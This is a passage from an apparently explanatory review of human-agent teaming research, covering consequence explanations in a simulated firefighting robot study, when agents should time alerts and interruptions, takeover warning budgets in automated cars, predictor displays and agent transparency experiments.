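The rescue results are even less informative about the value of explanations. Verhagen and colleagues deliberately made the task achievable, and most participants rescued every victim. The lowest result was 82%, so better decisions could barely have improved the outcome.

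### Responsibility, alarm or useful information?

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on more moral responsibility when an agent explains consequences. They suggest that these explanations both remind people of their duty to make sure things turn out well and tell them what is likely to happen, which philosophers usually think someone must know before being held responsible.

Apart from the takeovers themselves, their main support comes from interviews with 22 of the participants. Five people who had seen consequences said they took over decisions for reasons of human control and responsibility. Four people who had seen feature attributions also gave such reasons, although that group took over fewer decisions. Nobody in the group without extra information did. One person who had seen consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", but this refers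 to the sensitivity score, which all three groups saw.

Participants also rated how responsible they and the robot were for bad outcomes, but the results include these ratings only as part of the composite score. The conclusion about responsibility is therefore an inference from participants' behaviour.

How people behave can be a poor guide to how responsible they feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather, and choose an action within seven seconds. An AI system left six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group, and never blocked the correct action in the first nine situations.

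In the study by Faas and colleagues, people with a single available action made the best decisions but felt the least responsible for a crash. People with two, four or six available actions did not differ reliably from one another on either measure. The study did not test explanations, so its results do not contradict those of the firefighting experiment, but they show that researchers need to measure felt responsibility directly.

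Alarm may also explain some of the extra takeovers. A message that mentions victims dying or firefighters getting hurt may make any decision seem too dangerous to leave to a robot. Alarmed people would probably take over more decisions of every kind, while people acting out of responsibility would take over mainly the serious ones. Takeovers increased at most scores, with the largest increase at high ones, which partly fits both explanations.

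Even if takeovers clearly rose at high scores, alarm could still be the cause, because serious decisions tend to have more frightening consequences. Researchers could test this by describing the same consequences in neutral and dramatic terms. If only the dramatic version led to more takeovers, the effect would come from the wording.

The explanations may also have worked because they gave people the information they needed to decide, such as the advantages and drawbacks of evacuating first. Knowing only that smoke added 0.4 to a score isn't enough to make that decision. One participant who received no extra information didn't understand how the robot calculated the sensitivity, and judged each situation without it. If so, people may have taken over because they felt able to decide, whether or not they felt more responsible.

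Two bachelor's theses from the same research group suggest that changing the text of an explanation does not necessarily change how often people override a robot. Each tested 40 people on a similar firefighting task, with feature attributions as the standard explanation. *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time* (Ibanez, 2024) gradually shortened and simplified the explanations for half of the participants. They overrode 3% of the robot's choices about who should decide, compared with 6% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

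In *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) instead told half of the participants general rules, such as how often the robot's score stays below the threshold in certain conditions. This made no reliable difference to overrides either (p = 0.33). In both theses, the explanations covered why the robot had kept or handed over a decision, not what the decision might lead to. The results fit the idea that people respond specifically to explanations of consequences, but with 20 people in each group, both studies could have missed an effect as small as the one in the larger experiment.

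### What the experiment leaves open about delay

The task included delayed effects, but the experiment did not test the role of delay because all participants faced the same delays, as in Zhang's experiment. With 50 minutes left, the building became hotter than the safety threshold, which could make it too dangerous to send in firefighters. It cooled again if the team had put out more than 80% of the fires by the time 25 minutes remained. A participant who kept the robot searching could therefore lose the chance to rescue a critically injured victim much later.

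Participants could make a decision as soon as they took it over, and the researchers did not score how early people acted.

### From the experiment to a working robot

In a 2026 dissertation that includes the experiment, Verhagen concludes that responsible human-agent teamwork "requires agents to explain potential consequences of decisions". In the abstract, Verhagen writes more cautiously that the findings suggest people take on greater responsibility when agents do so. This wording fits the evidence better. To show that explanations are required, a study would have to find that teams without them act less responsibly. In this experiment, teams without them took over fewer decisions, but they rescued about as many victims as the other teams and had similar scores for meaningful human control.

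Verhagen also acknowledges that the dissertation's experiments mostly involved laypeople, simplified agents and single sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, with one person and one agent in each team. Experienced firefighters may already know the consequences that the explanations listed. They might learn less from the explanations, or they might see more quickly which consequences matter.

Another experiment in the dissertation found the opposite effect, with 72 people in a simulated search and rescue task relying more on an agent that explained itself. The two results are compatible because the tasks and explanations differed. Together they suggest that designers should choose what an agent explains based on whether people rely on it too much or too little.

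Verhagen then built a physical robot called TEAMS for searching smoke-filled buildings. The robot proposes three places to go next and explains its suggestions, and the operator picks one. This gives the operator a say in every move, but it may slow the search. In a trial, four people explored a median of 38% of the rooms with TEAMS and 88% by remote control, though TEAMS crashed less often.

TEAMS does not predict how a fire will spread or where victims will move, so it cannot work out the kind of consequences that Verhagen and colleagues wrote by hand for the simulated robots. Verhagen suggests adding a controller that forecasts these changes, which would need more computing power than the current one. Its forecasts would sometimes be wrong, whereas Verhagen and colleagues had designed the fire that their handwritten explanations described.

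## When should the explanation arrive?

Delaying a warning makes the forecast behind it more reliable but leaves less time to act, and may leave none. At minute 2, the rescue robot's only evidence might be a slightly warm corridor. By minute 8, it can determine with near certainty that the fire is heading for the stairs, but the leader can no longer do much about it.

### A rule for choosing the moment

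The agent should speak when the expected benefit of a warning most exceeds the cost of interrupting:

value of speaking = probability that the problem is real × benefit if the person responds now − cost of interrupting

In this invented example, a benefit of 10 means that the warning prevents all the harm. The fire reaches the stairs at minute 20. The leader takes 3 minutes to decide, and the order takes effect 12 minutes later. An alert at minute 2 therefore protects the stairs by minute 17, three minutes before the fire arrives. An alert at minute 5 protects them just as it arrives, and an alert at minute 8 takes effect at minute 23, when it can only limit the damage.

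| Time of alert | Probability that the stairs are in danger | Benefit if the leader responds now | Probability × benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Minute 5 | 0.7 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Minute 8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

If the penalty for interrupting is 1 point, the values are 3.0, 5.3 and 0.8, so minute 5 is the best moment. A constant penalty doesn't change which moment is best, but it can make staying silent better than speaking at any of them. If the leader is busy guiding a firefighter out of the building and the penalty is 7 points, the robot should say nothing about the stairs.

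A message that interrupts people may take only seconds to read, but they may not go back to what they were doing. *Executive Control*, a book chapter on how people manage multiple tasks, gives the example of an air traffic controller in Los Angeles in 1991 who positioned a plane on an active runway, turned to other matters and never came back to move it. Another plane then got clearance to land on the same runway.

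The table is harder to use during the fire because, at minute 2, the robot doesn't know that the probability will rise to 0.7. Suppose the probability is equally likely to rise to 0.7 or fall to 0.1 by minute 5. If the robot waits, half the time it will give an alert worth 5.3, and the other half it will stay silent, because the expected benefit of 0.1 × 9 would not outweigh the interruption. Waiting is therefore worth 2.65 on average, while an alert at minute 2 is worth 3.0. The robot should give the alert at minute 2, even though an alert at minute 5 would be worth more if the probability rose to 0.7.

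False alarms can reverse this result. Suppose the leader always follows the alert, and a needless deployment wastes search time worth 5 points. At minute 2, there is a 60% chance that the alert is false, so the expected loss is 3 points and the alert is worth nothing. At minute 5, with a 0.7 probability that the alert is correct, the expected loss is 1.5 points and the alert is worth 3.8. Waiting is worth 1.9 points on average, so the robot should wait. Early warnings therefore suit cases where a false alarm does little harm, such as asking someone to check a camera.

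### Allowing for the time a message takes

A few seconds hardly matter to the rescue leader, but a driver can run out of time to act before the car finishes speaking. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that accounts for this time. It describes each spoken message by its topic, its length and the word at which the listener knows enough to act, and it allows 0.3 seconds per word plus a delay before the listener reacts.

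On this account, word order strongly affects how soon a driver can act. "Shift right, car merging from the left side" has eight words, but the driver can act after hearing the first two. With a reaction delay of 0.6 seconds, the driver starts to move after 1.2 seconds. If "shift right" came at the end, the driver would start after 3 seconds, and a car moving at 100 km/h would travel another 50 metres before then.

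Hsu and colleagues trained the assistant by reinforcement learning. At each moment, it uses the recent situation and the person's recent actions to decide whether to stay silent or send a message. If it sends one, it chooses the topic, the length and the point at which the message should become clear, then picks a matching sentence from a prepared collection. A language model wrote the sentences and estimated how much a listener would understand after each word.

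The assistant had to guide simulated people in landing a spacecraft among danger zones they couldn't see, and in driving past merging cars. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Delays the assistant allowed for | Landing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 28% |
| Speaking time | 94% | 87% |
| Speaking time and reaction time | 97% | 93% |

Almost all of the improvement came from allowing for speaking time. The further gain from allowing for reaction time was small and could be due to chance, since the 87% figure for driving has a margin of 11 percentage points either way.

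The results also depended heavily on quick reactions. In the landing task, success fell to 11% or less when the simulated pilot took about 0.9 seconds to react instead of 0.6, even when the assistant had trained with the longer delay. No real people took part, and Hsu and colleagues leave it to future work to check the language model's estimates of comprehension against human listeners.

In a harder version of the landing task, the assistant learned to give short alerts while the craft was in danger and longer messages once it was stable. In the driving task, full messages led to more successes than bare commands (97% against 93%). But the simulated drivers were programmed to follow longer messages for longer, so this result partly reflects that assumption.

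If the robot puts the instruction first, as in "Send me to the stairs, or the fire will reach them at minute 20", a hurried leader may give the order before hearing the reason. The explanation then comes too late to help the leader judge whether the order is right. This may be acceptable when a car is about to hit something, but a leader who has three minutes should hear the consequences first.

### Deciding whether advice is worth an interruption

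Some systems work out the benefit of advice from how people have behaved in earlier tasks. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, present a method called TIC, for teams whose members can't see everything their teammates are doing. It works in four steps:

1. It learns from recordings of earlier tasks how people behave when they have a particular goal, such as fetching a certain box.
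2. During a new task, it estimates each person's current goal from their recent moves.
3. It predicts the team's result with those goals and with the best combination of goals.
4. If the improvement exceeds the cost of interrupting by more than a set margin, it recommends the best combination.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested *Socratic*, an AI coach built on this method, on people. In one task, two teammates have to carry heavy boxes to a truck together. The coach speaks only if it expects to save the team more than six steps, which covers one step for the interruption and a margin of five. If the teammates are heading for different boxes, the coach speaks when agreeing on one would save ten steps, but stays silent when it would save only four.

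The coach also assumes that people follow its advice 90% of the time. It uses this figure to update its estimate of what they will do after hearing the advice, but doesn't discount the advice's expected benefit by it. Advice that would save 6.5 steps if followed therefore passes the six-step threshold, even though its expected benefit is 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85 steps.

An agent can use a threshold to decide whether to speak now or stay silent, but not whether it would be better to speak later. In the stairwell example, a rule that required an expected benefit of more than 3 would alert the leader at minute 2, when the expected benefit is already 4.0. One version of TIC waits until it is sufficiently confident about people's goals, which would prevent some premature advice. However, no version worked best in all cases, and Seo and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose the version and its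 thresholds for each task.

The 2023 tests used only simulated teams, which always accepted the advice. The program identified team members' goals more than 80% of the time in two of the four tasks and about 60% in the other two. Teams still did better with its advice than without it, and needed relatively few interruptions.

In the tests of *Socratic*, forty people provided recordings for the coach to learn from. Sixty others then worked with a robot teammate online, and half of them also had the coach. Besides moving boxes, they had to rescue up to seven people from a flood.

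| Task | With the coach | Without the coach | Average number of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes (score, where each point is a step saved) | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood rescue (people saved) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Both improvements are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01), and the box scores already include a one-step deduction for each interruption. These are final outcomes, so they are stronger evidence of a benefit than ratings of helpfulness would be. But the coach could see the whole map, which the participants couldn't. People without the coach got no advice, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from good timing and how much from extra information.

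The task also paused whenever the coach gave advice and resumed when the participant clicked a button. A real fire would keep burning while the leader read, so the same advice could be more disruptive for a rescue team than it was for these participants.

Even so, timing was a weak point. Of the statements about the coach that participants rated in the flood task, only the one on timeliness did not receive more favourable than unfavourable answers. One participant said a late suggestion had wasted a few moves. Some lateness is hard to avoid because the coach can't detect a bad plan until people begin to follow it.

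The messages recommended a course of action but did not explain what would happen otherwise. The trial therefore supports well-timed advice, but doesn't show whether explaining the consequences would have helped or just made the messages take longer to read.

Another experiment with real people tested whether a robot can decide quickly enough when to speak. VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL's CommPlan AI helps robots efficiently collaborate with humans* reports that 15 people prepared meals alongside a robot arm. The robot had 0.3 seconds to decide which cup to fill next, whether to move or wait, and whether to say something. The people and the robot reportedly completed the work successfully. This shows that a robot can make such decisions at working speed, but not that it chose better moments to speak than a simpler rule would have.

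### Sending a notice before the request

An agent that is unsure whether it will need help can first send a notice that requires no decision. At minute 2, the rescue robot might say, "The stairs may be at risk. I will know more at minute 5." The leader can then look at the floor plan while the robot gathers evidence, and will need less time to understand an alert if the robot later sends one.

In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) developed a method for deciding when and in what form to give people who supervise self-adaptive systems advance notice of a task. An operator who has to switch tasks without warning may not understand the new one well enough to do it properly. A notice can give the operator time to learn the context, but the operator may ignore it.

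The method calculates whether a notice would improve the overall result, given the operator's training, the chance that the operator ignores the notice, and the state of the system. In an invented example, an operator handles a robot's request correctly 60% of the time without preparation and 90% of the time after reading a notice. If the operator reads half of all notices, sending one raises the success rate to 75%. If each success earns 10 points, the notice adds 1.5 points on average, so the robot should send it only if the distraction lowers the score by less than that.

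An earlier paper by Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describes operators by their opportunity, willingness and capability to act. A notice mainly improves capability, and does little for an operator who is away from the screen or doesn't trust the system.

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with an example in which people and robots deliver goods together. The example shows how the calculation works, but whether the method helps depends on how real operators respond to notices, which is hard to estimate in advance.

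### How much warning do drivers need?

Research on automated cars has measured people's responses to warnings in much more detail. A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then prompts the driver to take over. The time budget is how long the driver has to do so. The takeover time is how long the driver takes to start steering or braking deliberately, and the takeover buffer is whatever remains of the budget.

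*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019). In that meta-analysis, the average time drivers took to take control from the car ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A minority of drivers need much longer than average, so a car that allows only for the average will leave some of them without enough time. Drivers may respond faster in real cars than in simulators. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

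Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended with how long drivers took to respond. On average, the drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. Drivers need this buffer to understand the traffic and change lanes or brake. Similarly, an alert should leave enough time for the rescue leader to read it and for the order to take effect.

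Drivers also use up some of the extra time they get. A 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which the review includes, tested four time budgets at 60 km/h.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Going from 3 to 7 seconds added only 3.09 seconds of usable time, because drivers responded more slowly when they had longer.

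Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because studies tested different speeds and drivers and judged success differently. Many experiments use 7 seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10. Older drivers in Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15, but Huang and Pitts (2022) warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Liang and colleagues propose that results first improve and then decline gently as the time budget grows. Studies support the improvement better than the decline. The review doesn't measure the curve, but it describes experiments that could, with budgets ranging from far too short to far too long.

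*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) looked more closely at the buffer. In a simulator, 57 people rode in an automated car at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash site, it beeped and prompted them to take over. Each person did this nine times, with varying traffic and memory-task difficulty. Nobody crashed, and people who had 5 or 6 seconds left after taking control drove most smoothly and felt safest.

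Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds works best, but their experiment can't establish this. Everyone had the same 7 seconds, so only people who responded within about 2 seconds had 5 or 6 left. These quick responders may simply be better or more alert drivers. The study also couldn't show that more than 6 seconds is unnecessary, since almost nobody could have had that much left.

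Participants also said how much time they would have preferred, and slower drivers tended to want more:

preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who takes 5 seconds would want about 10.4. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. On average, this matched people's preferences with 13% less error than a fixed 7 seconds. Oddly, though, a driver who needs 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less warning than one who needs 3 seconds. No participant experienced the adjusted warning times, so their effect on safety is unknown.

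These drivers received a three-word command with no explanation. At 0.3 seconds per word, a 20-word explanation of the consequences would take 6 of the 7 seconds. Any explanation of why the driver must take over therefore has to come before the request.

One option is a two-stage warning, in which the first message prepares the driver and the second requires action. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, drivers were most satisfied with a 7-second gap between the two messages, and they also understood the situation well enough and drove well. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. Seven seconds is enough for about 23 spoken words, so a short explanation would fit into the first stage if the car can detect the problem that early.

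### Explaining before or after the car acts

A car can also explain its own actions, just before or just after it takes them. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when in-car assistants should talk, cites earlier research which found that people's ratings of explanations are affected by timing, perceived risk, cultural background, the difficulty of the driving and whether the explanation is correct. Explaining why a car acts can increase understanding and trust more than only describing the action.

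Such ratings don't show when an explanation best helps a driver intervene. If the car explains that it is about to brake for a cyclist, a driver who sees that the cyclist has turned off still has a chance to override it. An explanation after braking comes too late for that, but it may help the driver decide whether to trust the car at the next junction. It can also be more accurate, because the car no longer has to predict what the cyclist will do.

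### Explaining before the task

The strongest reason to explain consequences before a task begins is that people have time to read the explanations then. The health professionals in the triage study mostly ignored explanations during the task, though they later called them useful. Before the task, people can also ask questions and decide what the agent should do without consulting them.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends preparation for similar reasons. Under time pressure, people concentrate on the most noticeable information, consider fewer alternatives and tend to stick with their first choice. The stress of anticipating a deadline can have such effects even before it arrives. The paper suggests training with realistic scenarios and agreeing on "plays", rehearsed patterns of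 teamwork like those in a sports playbook. During the task, the agent should limit how much information it gives and adapt it to the person's attention.

They based these guidelines on existing research and two workshops with experts, and did not test them in an experiment. The psychological reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of a briefing people would remember in a burning building.

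A briefing also can't cover every situation. If a fire could start in any of 20 rooms and threaten any of three exits, there are 60 cases to explain, before considering where the victims are. People may still fail to apply what they have learned, like Brehmer and Elg's students, whose decisions did not improve over 60 training fires. An explanation during the task can address the one case that has arisen, using current information.

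The agent can explain in advance whatever will stay the same and leave the rest for later. Before the search, the rescue robot could explain that moving it to another floor takes about 12 minutes to have any effect, and that the search will stop in the meantime. During the fire, it would only need to say, "Fire at the stairs by minute 20. Decide by minute 8."

The briefing would also let the robot wait for better evidence. If the briefing cuts the time to read and decide from 3 minutes to 1, the latest useful alert moves from minute 5 to minute 7. Help would still arrive at minute 20, so the benefit of the alert would remain 9. If the probability that the stairs are in danger has risen to 0.8 by then, the expected benefit increases from 6.3 to 7.2.

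The two-minute saving is an assumption, and none of these studies compared the same explanation given before and during a task. A team could measure the saving in a drill by timing leaders' decisions with and without the briefing. The drill should come some days after the briefing, since a real fire is unlikely to start while the explanation is still fresh.

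## What do control rooms, uncrewed vehicles and medicine show about predicted outcomes?

An agent can also show a forecast as a line on a screen, which takes less time to read than a sentence. Engineers built such displays for slow machines long before AI agents existed. Experiments with these displays, and with agents that show the expected results of their advice, suggest that predictions often help people work faster and accept good advice. There is much less evidence that predictions help people reject bad advice, which intervening usually requires.

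Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which volunteers, often students, do a simplified task. Simulator studies reproduce a real workplace more closely, and field studies observe people in their everyday work or life. Field studies include the interruptions and false alarms that laboratory experiments leave out, but they often can't isolate what caused a result. For example, a hospital that installs a warning system may train its staff at the same time.

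### Drawing the future of a slow machine

A predictor display runs a mathematical model of the machine faster than real time, starting from the machine's present state, and draws the result. It repeats this continuously, so the operator can move a control and immediately see where the machine will end up.

A large ship shows why this helps. When the helmsman turns the rudder, the ship takes time to start turning, and it keeps turning for a while after the rudder is straight again. A simple model of the turn is:

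angle turned = R × (t − T × (1 − e^(−t/T)))

Here t is the time since the helmsman turned the rudder, R is the ship's eventual rate of turn, and T is the time constant, which measures how slowly the ship responds. If the helmsman straightens the rudder at time t, the ship will have turned by R × t in total when it settles. In this invented example, R is 0.5 degrees per second, T is 30 seconds and the helmsman wants to turn 60 degrees.

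| Time since turning the rudder | Angle turned so far | Final angle if the helmsman straightens the rudder now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5.5° | 15° |
| 60 seconds | 17° | 30° |
| 120 seconds | 45° | 60° |
| 150 seconds | 60° | 75° |

If a helmsman watches only the compass and straightens the rudder at 150 seconds, the ship turns 15 degrees too far. A predictor display shows the values in the right-hand column, so the helmsman knows to straighten the rudder at 120 seconds, when the compass still reads 15 degrees short. The display's prediction includes the turning that will continue after the rudder is straightened, which is the kind of calculation that players of the beer game failed to make.

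The designer has to decide which operator action to build into the forecast. A forecast with the rudder held where it is shows what happens if the operator does nothing, and one with the rudder straightened shows the result of intervening now. The forecast also has to cover the whole delay, since a 10-second forecast would leave out most of the extra turn.

Experiments don't always show that the benefit comes from the prediction itself. In a laboratory simulation of a power plant, people responded to faults faster when the display showed how readings had changed over time, whether or not it also showed a prediction of future values. The record of the past may therefore have provided much of the benefit.

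People may also like a prediction that doesn't help them. In an aviation experiment, pilots estimated how soon a reading would trigger an alert. They preferred a dial that also showed the value expected 5 seconds later, but their results did not support using it. Their estimates were affected most by whether the reading changed at a steady, slowing or varying rate. A person may still misjudge an uneven change after seeing one predicted value in the near future. For the rescue leader, "The fire will reach the stairs at minute 20" is more useful than the temperature expected in 5 seconds.

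### Controlling a robot over a time lag

An operator who steers a distant robot sees where it was a moment ago. If a vehicle travels at 36 km/h and its video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the vehicle is three metres ahead of where the video shows it.

Even such short delays affect people's work. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people steered a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Both speed and accuracy first dropped reliably when the delay was between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers think participants slowed down deliberately to keep the robot under control. Judging by the statistics, only ten people took part, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

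Predictive displays are meant to close this gap by showing what the robot should be seeing now. Early versions calculated the new view from the robot's known motion and camera geometry, according to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026). Displays for remote vehicles have typically added graphics to the delayed video. More recent systems generate the missing frames with neural networks, but their developers usually built them for structured settings and did not test how accurately they predict a changing scene under delay.

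*Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) reports a laboratory test of a preview image for remote ultrasound, in which an operator moves a distant probe over a patient's body. Fifteen people performed five scans each. The preview made it much easier to find the right view of a blood vessel, and participants finished significantly faster with it. It made little difference to how long they took to sweep the probe in a straight line, since they did this carefully whatever the delay.

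With the preview, a delay of 500 milliseconds did not significantly increase completion time or effort. The researchers conclude that the preview fully compensated for the effort this delay caused, though a test with 15 people could have missed a small remaining effect. At longer delays, participants followed the vessels more accurately and pressed more evenly with the new system than with the conventional one.

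These previews cover a fraction of a second, when little is likely to change except the machine's own movement. The rescue leader needs a forecast for 12 minutes ahead, and in that time the fire can spread, doors can open and people can move. A preview of the robot's camera view would help someone steer it around a corner, but would not help the leader decide whether to send it to the stairs.

### Three levels of agent transparency

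When a machine plans its own actions, the operator needs to know more than where it is heading. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sets out what an agent should tell its human teammates. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and what it wants to achieve.
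- Level 2 covers its reasons.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is.

For the rescue robot, level 1 might be "I am searching the third floor", and level 2 might add "because I detected a warm shape in the next room". Consequence explanations belong to level 3, which would add "I will probably reach it in four minutes, but the fire may reach the stairs at minute 20".

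Transparency is a broader idea, though. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which describes tests in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, defines it as making automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly observable. A display can therefore be transparent without predicting anything, so evidence for transparency in general may not support consequence explanations.

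### Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

The best-known test of the model is a 2016 laboratory experiment by Mercado and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants gave orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a main plan and a backup for every mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. As transparency increased, people made better decisions and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

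Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run several similar experiments. In each mission, a participant chooses between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The mission determines how much each factor counts, and conditions such as rain change the figures. An automated adviser recommends one vehicle and is usually right.

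In a hypothetical mission, travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Drone 1 would take 12 minutes in good weather, but rain on its route raises that to 18. Drone 2 takes 15 minutes, so it is the better choice. The adviser does not account for the rain and recommends drone 1. With low transparency, the participant sees only the weight the adviser gave each factor. With high transparency, a bar shows the adviser's estimate of 12 minutes for drone 1, with no rain symbol above it. A participant who compares this with the map can spot the mistake.

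The table compares high with low transparency in these experiments.

| Experiment | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students | More often | No reliable difference | Faster | Lower |
| Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, second experiment, 88 people | More often | No reliable difference | Faster | No reliable difference |
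| Pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues of up to six experiments | More often | No reliable difference | Faster | Lower |

The pooled analysis includes the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which 73 students were no more accurate with high transparency. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with the same kind of task, found that higher transparency improved accuracy, speed and workload.

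Overall accuracy can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, which is a problem if predictions are meant to improve interventions. Suppose an adviser gives 100 recommendations and 75 are right. Without extra information, people accept 80% of the right ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they make 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions. With a more transparent adviser, they accept 88% of the right ones and still reject 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 66 + 15 = 81 correct decisions, but they still accept ten wrong recommendations.

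In the vehicle experiments, high transparency made people more inclined to agree with the adviser, but they caught no more of its mistakes, even though the display contained the evidence. Explaining consequences led to more overrides in the firefighting experiment, but that robot explained the possible harms of both options, while the vehicle adviser explained why its own choice was better. A robot that presents its forecast as support for its plan may persuade the leader not to intervene.

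### Did the projected outcomes make the difference?

These experiments usually added the adviser's reasons and projections at the same time, so they can't show which of the two helped. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating their effects. Each of the 142 students in the study used one of three displays. One gave no extra information, the medium-transparency display showed each vehicle's final score for each factor, and the high-transparency display also showed how weather, traffic and other conditions had changed each score. Everyone did half of the missions with a recommendation and half without.

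| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 | Not compared |
| Medium | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 | 2.14 |
| High | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 | 2.57 |

People with the high display were about four seconds faster than those with the medium one, although they had more to look at. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the display's simple symbols. The high display did not make people reliably more accurate than the medium one, with or without a recommendation.

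In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the medium display already gave the predicted result, such as a travel time of 18 minutes. The high display added the calculation behind it, 12 minutes plus 6 for rain. They class the high display as level 3 because it shows the projected impact of each condition, but the added calculation is closer to a feature attribution. The experiment suggests that people can use a prediction more quickly when they see how it was calculated, but it doesn't show what the prediction itself contributed.

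Extra information improved accuracy only when the adviser also made a recommendation. Without one, people had to work out the choice from the figures themselves, and the figures did not reliably help. People who received no recommendation were slightly better at noticing whether the information was accurate (94% against 93%), and Gegoff and colleagues infer that they examined it more closely. An agent that explains consequences without recommending anything may therefore encourage people to check its forecast but also leave them with more work.

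None of these vehicle tasks had an effect delay. Participants learned after each mission whether they had chosen correctly, and they lost only time by waiting. The experiments measured whether people chose the right plan of two, not whether they acted in time.

### Explanations that people have to ask for

An agent could save the leader's time by explaining consequences only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by letting participants choose high or low transparency for each mission. On average, participants asked for high transparency on 41% of missions. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for it and 12 always did.

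Participants asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when it was high-risk, even though they had been told that a wrong choice would then cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose did not make people more accurate than having either display all the time.

This is a problem in systems with delayed effects. The rescue leader's decision seems easy at minute 5, so a leader who asks for explanations only when a decision looks hard would not ask for the most important one. The agent has to provide that explanation without being asked.

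### Showing where the missiles will land

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey) reports a 2022 experiment that seems to count against level 3. In an online game, 180 people defended cities by shooting down missiles, about 30% of which were going to miss anyway. Each person saw one of six displays. The table shows how their results changed compared with playing without help.

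| Display | Level assigned | Dangerous missiles hit | Share of hits that were on dangerous missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats | 1 | −1 point | −1 point |
| Numbers showing which to hit first | 1 | +4 points | +5 points |
| Markers sized by priority | 2 | +7 points | +1 point |
| Predicted paths of the missiles | 2 | +3 points | +5 points |
| The agent's planned sequence of targets | 3 | −9 points | −1 point |
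| A graph of the team's performance | 3 | 0 points | +2 points |

(Points are percentage points.)

Daronnat and colleagues found no clear improvement from the two level 3 displays. One showed where the agent intended to aim, and the other showed whether the team was doing better or worse, but neither showed what would happen to the cities. The display of the missiles' paths did predict an outcome, because it showed which city each missile would hit if nobody stopped it. The researchers classed it as level 2 because it also explains why the agent aims at certain targets.

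If the path display counts as a consequence explanation, the experiment is weak evidence that such explanations help. Players who saw the paths wasted fewer shots on harmless missiles, but seeing the agent's plan did not help players choose their own targets. This fits the earlier distinction between explaining what an agent intends and explaining what will happen without an intervention. However, a missile takes only seconds to land, and players could see the result of each shot almost at once.

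Ratings of situation awareness did not differ reliably between the displays, even where performance did. The participants may not have noticed how much a display helped them.

### What reviews of the research found

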